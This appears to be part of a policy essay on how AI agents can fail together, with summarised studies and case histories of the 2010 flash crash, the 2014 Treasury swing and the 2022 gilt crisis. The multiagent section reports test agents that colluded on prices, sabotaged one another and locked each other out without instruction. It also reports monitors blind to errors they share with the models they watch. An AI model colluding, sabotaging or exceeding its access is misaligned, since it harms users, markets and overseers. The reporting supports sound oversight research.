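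If the 20 agents were spread over four industries, five in each, a sector regulator that compared its own five would discover that they fail together, but not that the other 15 fail at the same time. It would prepare to lose five agents when the country could lose all 20. Sector regulators would have to combine their test results to learn how far the correlation extends.

### Different models, same mistakes

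The figure of one half is invented. Researchers have begun to measure how much real models have in common, mostly using large language models, the text-trained models that most current agents run on. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

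Two good models will agree most of the time because they are both right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, the models matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

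Models from the same company shared more of their mistakes, but the effect was small, about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

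*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calls supplier labels weak proxies for independence. A regulator that finds ten banks using models from five companies therefore can't assume that the banks are unlikely to fail together. The paper argues that a useful audit has to compare how the models behave, and then check that comparison against the kind of failure that matters.

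Models can share wrong answers more often than chance would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who sit the same exam also share mistakes, so shared mistakes don't by themselves show that models work the same way. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models appear to agree too much can depend heavily on how independence is defined and which models and questions are chosen.

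That objection matters if the question is whether AI agents fail together more than the people they replace, because answering it requires a comparison with people, which the leaderboards don't offer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that different models' answers on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do, but creative tasks are quite different from buying electricity. If the question is whether the same forecast could mislead 20 agents, it hardly matters whether the fault lies in their training or in a forecast that would have misled anyone.

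Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect job applicants. Twenty companies with the same job description each used a randomly chosen model to rank CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the companies had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Part of the difference is justified, since a weak candidate should do badly with any sensible employer. But no employer in the simulation could have told from its own records which of the applicants it rejected had also been rejected by every other company.

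AI monitors may also miss mistakes they share with the systems they watch. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most, which supports Anderson's advice to choose a monitor from a different model family. But the bias also extended to other companies' models, so a monitor from a competitor is less independent than it looks.

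### The same agents in a good market and a bad one

The fact that models choose the same wrong answers in a test does not show that they would crash a market together. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. In each, a share had a true value, a market price, a recent trend, a level of volatility and some analysts' opinions. The researchers estimated how strongly each model traded to close the gap between price and value, then set that part aside to see whether the rest of the behaviour, such as the response to trends, was similar across models.

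Suppose this leftover behaviour has variance σ² for each agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents. The variance of the average across N agents is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents join the market, but the second does not, much like the harm from a shared fault in Nagaraj and Lee's model. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding agents could not bring the average below 0.010. Roughly half of the variation was therefore common to the models. This happens to match the share in the invented example, but it measures trading habits, many of them harmless, rather than errors.

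Pairs of more capable models were again more alike. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect from having the same provider, but this probably doesn't conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. Ross and colleagues' seven models make only 21 pairs, too few to reveal a small effect, while Kim and colleagues had tens of thousands of pairs on Hugging Face.

Ross and colleagues then built a market in one asset. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and later fell to 90. AI agents, all running the same model, traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Agents that run the same model can be good for a market, as long as they have accurate information.

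In the last experiment, every agent still saw the true value, but in every round it also read eight false comments that this figure was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing errors now grew with the number of AI agents, reaching five to seven times the baseline when AI agents did all the trading. Only 42% of the orders from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the right direction, whereas every order had done so with ordinary, mixed commentary.

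This was a harsh test, because the commentary was unanimous and constant, and it told the agents to trade on the lower figure. Real trading firms read different sources and have different clients. Ross and colleagues also ran each condition only a few times. Still, the same agents that steadied the market in the earlier experiment wrecked it in this one, and a supervisor who had approved them after the first would have had no warning of the second. The supervisor would have needed to watch the source that all the agents read. Such a source can have customers in many industries, as the weather service in the invented case did.

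### Groups of agents in Anthropic's tests

The experiments so far mostly concern agents that never interact directly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes tests of agents that do, using several versions of the company's Claude model. It reports that agents with similar instructions and the same underlying model tend to make the same choices even when they have endless alternatives. In one test, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name.

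That coincidence did little harm, but the same habit did serious harm when the agents had to share a limited resource. In another test, each agent managed a queue of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a slot as often as 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. This is the clearest laboratory example so far of a failure between systems, because asking again is sensible for one agent and the harm came entirely from all of them doing it.

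The pricing test put three to eight agents with the same costs in competition and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When they could message one another privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. The experimenters could see this directly, whereas the economists who studied German petrol stations had to infer something similar from years of margins. A competition authority looking for incriminating messages would have found none in the version without private channels.

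Anthropic also tested how agents behave when their tasks conflict. It asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. All the models it tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, although no user had asked for anything improper. Some ended the conflict by locking the others out.

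How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each. With Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all. So developers can improve this behaviour, but greater capability won't necessarily fix it. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. If agents did this while fighting over a hospital's booking system, they could disrupt the hospital before they reached a truce.

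Groups of agents can also achieve more, whether good or harmful, than their members can separately. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, with a shared forum and instructions to check one another's findings. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and made roughly half of its finds in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. But they had only 12 flaws in common, so testing the agents separately would have missed most of what the group could find.

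Another test resembles the problem facing regulators. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these together favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Anthropic notes that groups of people have the same weakness. If the FCA or anyone else uses AI agents to spot patterns across firms, giving one agent all the data may work better than having several agents confer.

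All of this involved one company's models, in settings that company designed, and often with identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less alike because they will have different histories and different makers. Different histories should make them less alike, but the results on shared errors are a reason to expect a smaller effect from different makers.

### How much firms have handed over

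Financial firms mostly keep their agents away from important decisions, so these experiments don't yet matter much in finance. The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered the detailed questions, 80% used agents to support decisions that people made, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). At 46% of firms, agents acted on their own within fixed rules, and at 22%, agents needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year.

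JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) found traders confident that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal contacts would keep them in work for a while. Traders have an interest in saying so, but their employers seem to agree.

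But the 2% is less reassuring than it looks, because a failure between systems doesn't require broad autonomy. In the invented case, the lorries charged under a price ceiling and the trading agent had a loss limit, so both were acting within fixed rules in the survey's terms and would have belonged with the 46%. The programs that priced a textbook at $24 million had virtually no autonomy. A supervisor interested in interactions should care less about how freely each agent acts than about how many agents respond to the same thing, which the published figures don't measure.

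They do cover shared dependencies, which have grown faster than autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024, and three companies accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships. The Chinese summary adds that only 24% of firms said they thoroughly understood the systems they bought, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The survey is small and self-reported, so actual understanding could well be lower.

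The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, states that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them, and that common technologies and suppliers are deepening connections across the financial system. The Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could speed up the movement of deposits and investments, leaving less time to respond, even if each agent did what its owner intended (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). It also judged that agents still had a limited role in the financial system's essential functions, and wanted safeguards to grow as agents gained authority. Both judgements are about finance, and the Committee is not responsible for other sectors.

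Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, had made a similar case ten days earlier in a speech in Milan, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Barr argued that if traders rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, they may respond to news in the same way, and a shared flaw or a manipulated input could then disrupt a whole market. Ross and colleagues simulated something close to this. Barr's argument is a forecast for now, because he also said that traders were not yet widely using generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

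Barr also warned of the kind of bank run that Hammond and colleagues described, in which agents move the deposits, but that is a forecast too. He did report that large banks have already caught agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable authority. Business Quarter notes that some institutions have responded by restricting outside agents' access to accounts. That may slow a run, though a bank that blocked its customers' agents during a panic could easily make the panic worse.

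Barr's speech followed a Federal Reserve report in which 87% of the people consulted named AI as a risk to the financial system. Their reasons included cyberattacks, the debts behind the AI boom and the chance that disappointing profits would pull down share prices, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The 87% figure is therefore poor evidence that people in finance expect agents to fail together.

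Central banks are trying to replace some of this forecasting with experiments. The simulations that Breeden described to Parliament appear to be *Project Logos* (2026), which the BIS runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market, and the researchers compare their choices with those of managers following simple rules. They want to identify what makes the models' decisions more or less correlated. They also plan to examine whether stress amplifies the effect and what might reduce it, according to the BIS outline.

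The project had published no results by its last update in June 2026, and the Bank still described the work as under way in late November. The project's comparison with rule-following managers will be particularly useful because financial firms already herd without AI, and supervisors need to know how much the models would add to that herding. Even a clear answer would apply only to portfolio managers, since the artificial market doesn't include other sectors such as electricity and road freight.

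### One faulty update in many industries

The best-known recent failure to hit many industries at once came from a faulty software update, not from AI. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers an update to Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The update made Falcon look for a twenty-first value in a list of 20, which crashed the Windows computers that received it. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments and operations, and banks and broadcasters lost services.

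This was almost purely a correlated failure. The hospitals went down because they had bought the same product as the airlines, to make themselves safer, and not because the airlines had gone down. A fault in less than 1% of machines could do so much damage because the companies most likely to pay for good security software are large ones that run important services. A health regulator checking whether each hospital was properly protected against attacks would probably have counted Falcon in the hospital's favour.

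The events of that day give some support to each of the four answers about who should watch. CrowdStrike had the best view, since it knew which machines had received the update, and it withdrew the update after 78 minutes. But its own checks had passed the faulty file, and the withdrawal came too late for many computers, which had already crashed and had to be repaired by hand. A simple limit on the rollout would have helped more than any watcher. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a small share of customers first, as it later promised to do, most of the others would never have noticed the fault.

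A cross-sector body could have found out beforehand that airlines, hospitals and banks all depended on CrowdStrike's updates, and asked how the company released them, though it could not have found the error in the file. The best argument for sector regulators is that recovery happened firm by firm. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while its main competitors were back to normal much sooner, so an aviation regulator had plenty to ask about. Closing the remaining gap in the law on shared suppliers would also help, as CrowdStrike is not among the nine companies that the UK Treasury has designated.

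AI agents could plausibly fail in the same way after a faulty update to a model, as in the earlier example of the misread dates. Such a failure could be harder to notice than the CrowdStrike one, because slightly worse decisions by an agent are less obvious than a crashed computer. But this is an inference from how companies distribute models. The public record contains no comparable failure of AI agents across several industries, and the July 2026 breach ran from one AI company to another.

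It is also uncertain how far shared errors would spread between industries without a faulty update. Kim and colleagues gave their models the same questions, as did Ross and colleagues. But an agent that schedules operations and an agent that trades electricity rarely face the same question, so a common weakness in their models might show up at different times and do unrelated harm. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results hold outside finance. The danger is greatest where agents in different industries read the same signal, such as a forecast or a price, and nobody has measured how common that is.

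### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages. In the same week, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide halt to US flights in 25 years. Many people suspected a connection, and some suspected AI. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

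A lack of evidence for a link doesn't prove there was none, and how much weight it deserves depends on who examined which systems. Each organisation could examine its own. That is enough to rule out a repeat of CrowdStrike, because several victims of the same bad update would soon have traced it to the same supplier. Separate checks are less reliable for ruling out a shared cause that takes a different form in each organisation.

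According to the Associated Press report, AI has found so many software flaws that organisations are hurrying to repair them. Hurried repairs can break things, so this could be a common cause of the outages. The US director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of work, but nobody has shown that it contributed to the others. If it contributed to even one of them, that outage and the NSA's would share a cause even though the software, suppliers and faults were different. The engineers at each organisation would have found their own bug and honestly reported no connection.

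To test this idea, someone would have to ask all five organisations what they changed in the days before the outage, and why. The US government can ask the NSA and the FAA, which are its own agencies, and JPMorgan's supervisors can ask the bank, but they cannot demand the same records from Apple. The FAA was in an unusual position because it both regulates American aviation and runs the network that failed.

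The cluster could also have been a coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and that each has one at random every two years on average. That is about two outages a week, and five or more would fall in the same week a little over twice a year with no common cause. If each organisation had such an outage only once in ten years, a week like that would happen once in nearly 400 years, and coincidence would be a poor explanation. The five organisations could not tell which rate was closer to the truth by studying their own faults. Someone would need to have recorded outages across all the organisations for years beforehand.

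## What regulators could see in the market crises of 2010, 2014 and 2022

Financial markets have the kind of records that nobody had for the outages of November 2026. Every trade has a recorded time, price and account, and supervisors can demand more detail. If supervisors still struggle to trace a failure between systems in these markets, nobody should expect it to be easier in road freight or hospital software. In 2010, 2014 and 2022, a major market moved sharply in ways that no single firm's conduct explained, and each time several authorities shared the oversight.

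### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The trouble started in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The busiest share future was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report of September 2010.

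At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The press named the company as Waddell & Reed. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. It sold all the contracts in about twenty minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

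At first, high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try never to hold much, bought many of the contracts. Other traders bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market, overseen by the CFTC, to the share market, overseen by the SEC. At about 2:41 the high-frequency firms began selling the contracts they had bought. Few other buyers were left, so they sold largely to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

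The rapid resale mattered because of the 9% rule. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the high-frequency firms then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. Whoever wrote the rule had assumed that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales, but much of the trading that afternoon came from firms trying to get rid of the same contracts.

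By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. In the last half-second the price fell by more than 1%. This set off an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which stopped E-mini trades for five seconds but let people enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover, even though the program was still selling.

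The pause applied only to futures. In the share market, many investors had left orders to sell automatically if a price dropped far enough, and there were now almost no buyers to fill them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a penny. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. Afterwards CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits in both markets. The proposal would have suited CME's own business, but it was also sensible.

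The CFTC could study the futures side fairly easily. All E-mini trading is on one platform, and the exchange gives the agency a record that identifies the account on each side of a trade. The SEC had no such record for shares, which traded in many places. Its staff had to assemble data on more than 19 billion shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, as Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) reported.

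According to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010), the SEC and CFTC published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash and their full report on 1 October. They took almost five months to explain about half an hour of trading. Poor relations between the agencies did not cause the delay. Compliance Week noted that they had already recommended a joint advisory committee in October 2009, and that the committee would discuss the crash at its meeting on 24 May.

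### The argument over what caused it

Euromoney's *Hot potato may be a red herring* reported that many traders didn't accept that one fund's sale had caused the crash. Waddell & Reed pointed out in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that 5.7 million E-mini contracts changed hands that day, so the 75,000 it sold were about 1%. That daily share is a poor guide to the minutes that mattered, when the program was aiming for 9% of the trade. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, took a middle position in *Crash Cart* (2010), writing that there was "no one culprit" but that the markets "went into shock" when the sale began.

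*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. It found that high-frequency firms traded much as usual during the crash, with the same second-by-second link between price changes and their holdings as on the earlier days. Slower firms that also bought and quickly resold contracts did change their behaviour. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 without much lower prices. A supervisor who checked a typical high-frequency firm for odd behaviour that afternoon would probably have found none.

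This evidence is strong because it covers every account in the market, but it isn't an independent check on the official report. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official account of the E-mini relied partly on an early version of their paper. Kirilenko and colleagues also list rival explanations. One group of economists found abnormal trading patterns in the hours before the sale. Another argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a large share fund may have broken down.

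In April 2015, at the request of the United States, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from the family home in west London. Sarao had used a program to place large E-mini sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, an illegal practice known as spoofing, which made other traders think a wave of selling was coming. US authorities alleged that these orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016 and was sentenced to home detention in 2020.

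Economists still disagree about how much the orders mattered. Sarao had switched the program off about five minutes before the E-mini reached its low, so it can't be the whole explanation. The delay in connecting him to the crash is more revealing, because the CFTC had better data on this market than the SEC had on shares, and the official report still did not mention him. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cover only completed trades, so they omit withdrawn orders. Investigators had concentrated on who sold, but part of the trouble may have come from sell orders that Sarao withdrew before they could trade.

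### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC lacked data, so it ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of US trading in shares and share options. It tracks each order from its creation through any routing, change, cancellation or trade, according to Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026). Because it includes cancelled orders, it should show spoofing as well as completed trades. It would also have saved SEC staff much of the work they did in 2010.

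The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in 2020, ten years after the crash.

The SEC's audit trail covers only the markets the SEC regulates, so it leaves out futures. If the events of 6 May 2010 happened again, the SEC would still need the CFTC's records to find the futures sale that started them.

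In March 2026 the SEC also allowed the exchanges to delete audit trail data more than three years old, as part of changes that should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Prosecutors took almost five years to charge Sarao, so a similar case in the share market could now come to light after the evidence has been deleted.

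The biggest dispute has been over funding. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 plan to fund the database, which would cost Wall Street billions of dollars in fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). The plan let exchanges pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis (Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*). The court left the database in place.

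In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a brokers' association returned to the same court to challenge it. The Cato Institute backed them in May (Berry and Coleman, 2026, *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*).

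On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself. It would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would pay, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so for now the existing system continues under funding rules that a court may strike down.

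Public funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but it would also let a future Congress underfund the database with a single budget cut. Sixteen years after the crash, American regulators are still arguing about who should pay for the database and who should control the spending. Anyone who wants a similar record of what AI agents do should settle both questions early.

### Twelve minutes in the Treasury market

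On 15 October 2014 something comparable happened in the market for US government debt, the most heavily traded government bond market in the world. At 9:33 a.m. the yield on the ten-year Treasury security began to fall, meaning its price was rising. The yield dropped by 0.16 percentage points in about six minutes and regained most of that in the next five. Its range over the whole day was 0.37 points. Since 1998 the daily range had been wider only three times, always after a major policy announcement. The only notable news that morning was a slightly weak report on retail sales, released an hour before the yield began to fall.

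The Treasury writes the rules for dealers in government securities. The SEC, the banking regulators and an industry body examine the dealers and enforce those rules, depending on the kind of firm. The CFTC regulates Treasury futures. But trading programs link the futures and securities markets so closely that a price change in one reaches the other in about five milliseconds. No agency could therefore explain a sudden move by looking only at the market it oversaw.

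Staff from five agencies (the Treasury, Federal Reserve, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC) therefore worked together on *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015). The CFTC already received a full record of futures trades, but the staff had to get data on trades in Treasury securities from the two main private trading platforms. The two sets of records identified firms differently, so someone had to match the firms in one to those in the other. The staff also obtained data for 16 other days to see what was unusual about October 15.

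They could then describe the twelve minutes in detail. Volume was six to ten times its normal level, yet the quantity on offer at any moment had fallen to about a fifth of that year's average. The banks that deal in Treasuries had widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time some offered almost nothing for sale. High-frequency firms kept that gap narrow but offered smaller quantities. Both are ordinary ways for a firm to protect itself when prices are volatile, but when every firm does one or the other, even a modest order moves the price a long way.

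The staff found no single cause, and no unusually large trade coincided with the swing. A wave of cancelled orders had slowed the futures exchange just beforehand, and some firms had traded with themselves more often than usual, but the staff could not tell whether either contributed.

The swing more likely came from many firms pulling back from trading at once than from a single cause. A single cause might still have been in data the staff did not have, on trades between dealers and their customers, interest-rate swaps (contracts to exchange one kind of interest payment for another) and options. Some people in the market suspected that dealers had been buying Treasuries to cover themselves against losses on options, which would have pushed yields down further. But purchases on that scale should have changed the dealers' overall positions, and the staff saw only modest changes in anyone's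 position during those minutes.

The joint report came out in July 2015, nine months after the event. The swing had ended by itself. The agencies promised to study the data they had and to coordinate better, and since 2017 brokers have had to report their Treasury trades to the industry body. The trade data will make the next investigation quicker, but it won't help an official judge at 9:36 in the morning whether the market will have righted itself by 9:45.

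### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Britain's crisis was much slower, involved few trading programs and came closer to doing lasting damage. It started with a sensible precaution by pension schemes that had promised their members fixed incomes for life. When interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those promises. Schemes therefore buy long-term British government bonds, called gilts, which gain value when rates fall. Many schemes could not afford enough gilts to match their promises, so they put money into funds that borrowed to buy more. The industry calls this liability-driven investment, or LDI.

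Suppose a scheme has promised pensions worth 100 and owns assets of 90. It puts 25 into an LDI fund and keeps 65 in shares, property and company bonds. The fund borrows 75 and holds gilts worth 100. Then the yield on long-term gilts rises by one percentage point, which cuts the price of these gilts by about a fifth. The value of the promised pensions also falls by a fifth. The scheme now owes 80 and has 70, made up of its other assets of 65 and a remaining stake of 5 in the fund. The precaution has kept the shortfall at 10.

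The fund is in serious trouble, though. It holds gilts worth 80 and still owes 75, so its own money has fallen from 25 to 5. To get back to holding gilts worth four times its own money, it needs another 15 from the scheme. The scheme can afford this, but its trustees may need a week or more to agree, sell something and send the cash. If the fund's lenders won't wait, it has to sell gilts worth 60. When many funds sell together, they push the price down and the yield up, so each of them has to sell again. If the yield rises by about 1.3 points in total, the fund's own money is gone.

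On 23 September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. The yield on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% at the close on 22 September to about 5% by the evening of 27 September. LDI managers warned the Bank of England that several funds were about to owe more than they owned. The Bank expected forced sales of at least £50 billion of long-term gilts, in a market that normally traded about £12 billion of them a day. On the morning of 28 September it promised to buy gilts for a limited period, and yields fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total and had sold them all by January 2023.

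Jon Cunliffe, Breeden's predecessor as deputy governor, explained the mechanism in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 5 October, twelve days after the tax announcement. In 2010, American regulators took the same time to publish preliminary findings that did not settle the cause. The Bank was quicker to explain the cause partly because the managers telephoned it, and partly because it had known about the mechanism for years.

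### Who was responsible for the pension funds' borrowing

The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes' trustees. Its main concern was whether members would get their pensions, and by that standard the borrowing looked like good management. The FCA supervised the managers based in Britain. Most of the pooled funds, which invest for many smaller schemes at once, were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg, so the Central Bank of Ireland and its counterpart in Luxembourg supervised them. The PRA supervised the British banks that lent to the funds, which held good collateral against those loans.

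Each of these authorities could reasonably have been satisfied with the part it oversaw. To see the loop, someone had to know how much the funds had borrowed, how quickly the schemes could send them cash and how much selling the gilt market could absorb. The pooled funds were the weakest point, because a manager had to collect money from dozens of separate schemes. They made up only about 10% to 15% of the LDI market, so an official who looked first at the largest pension schemes would have missed them at first.

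The Bank's Financial Policy Committee was responsible for putting this together. In November 2018 it published a review of borrowing outside the banks, which drew attention to the demands for cash that pension schemes would face if interest rates rose suddenly and said that someone needed to monitor the risk. This was almost four years before those demands nearly brought down the market. The Pensions Regulator surveyed large schemes about their borrowing the year after the review.

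They misjudged the size of the shock. Cunliffe told Parliament that the rise in yields was far larger and faster than anything in the historical record, and so probably beyond what firms and regulators had tested for. That is a fair defence up to a point, since nobody can prepare for every possible price. But past prices are a poor guide when the funds' own selling would help to set the new ones. Researchers at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling. A test that took the rise in yields as given, and checked only whether each fund would survive it, would have missed the effect of the funds' selling on prices.

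Fixing the problem also took several authorities. In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The Irish and Luxembourg authorities set a minimum of three points for their funds in 2024. In the example above, a fund able to survive a three-point rise could borrow only about 50, instead of 75, against gilts worth 100. The Bank has also created a way to lend to pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds in a crisis, so that it may not have to buy gilts next time.

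### Missing data, authority or attention

Missing data was the main reason the 2010 and 2014 crises took so long to explain, and American regulators have spent heavily on filling the gaps. It contributed less to the crises themselves. Complete records of the share market would not have saved anyone on 6 May 2010, because the whole fall in the E-mini took thirteen minutes. The CFTC had complete records of futures trades and still took years to find Sarao. Long before the 2022 crisis, the Bank had enough information to describe the danger.

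Lack of authority was a more serious problem in Britain. The Bank's committee could advise the Pensions Regulator but not give it orders, and it had no power over a fund in Dublin. In 2010 the SEC and the CFTC had ample powers between them. Rules in place since 1988 halted trading in both shares and share futures if share prices fell far enough, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger a halt. The Treasury market in 2014 shows that agencies can work well together after an event even if none of them was responsible for the whole market before it.

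Lack of attention seems to have been the largest obstacle to prevention. Before each crisis, supervisors could have asked what would happen if many firms followed their own sensible rules at the same time. For LDI funds, they could have found the answer with little more than the arithmetic above and some telephone calls about how long trustees take to send money. The Bank came close to asking in 2018, but then left much of the follow-up to a regulator whose job was to protect pensions and which saw the borrowing as a solution.

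This partly supports the case for a cross-sector body, since somebody has to be responsible for asking about combined behaviour. But Britain already had a body with that responsibility for finance, so having one was not enough. The evidence for sector regulators is stronger than one might expect. The Bank stopped the gilt crisis within a day of the managers' warning, while an observer without its power to buy bonds could only have alerted the Bank.

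### How far trading programs resemble AI agents

The program that sold 75,000 contracts acted without a person approving each sale, but it hardly counts as AI. It followed one short rule. Anyone who read that rule alongside a description of high-frequency trading could have predicted that resale would speed up the selling. Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour this way. Ross and colleagues could only estimate their models' trading habits by experiment, and a stream of false comments was enough to disrupt those habits.

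The agents that flooded a computer system with requests in Anthropic's queue test made the same kind of mistake as the selling program. Both kept going while the system they were using was failing, because their instructions did not mention its state. A language model could at least notice a collapsing price and ask its owner whether to continue. But it might not ask, and a firm that wanted the sale finished by four o'clock might instruct it not to.

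Trading programs also work in an unusually simple and well-recorded setting. An E-mini program can only trade, and it does so on one platform, under an account number that the exchange passes to the regulator. An AI agent may read the news, move money, message a supplier and book a lorry within the same hour, and no single record would show all of it. The SEC had difficulty in 2010 because shares traded in many places. Investigators studying agents outside finance would first have to find out where the agents had acted.

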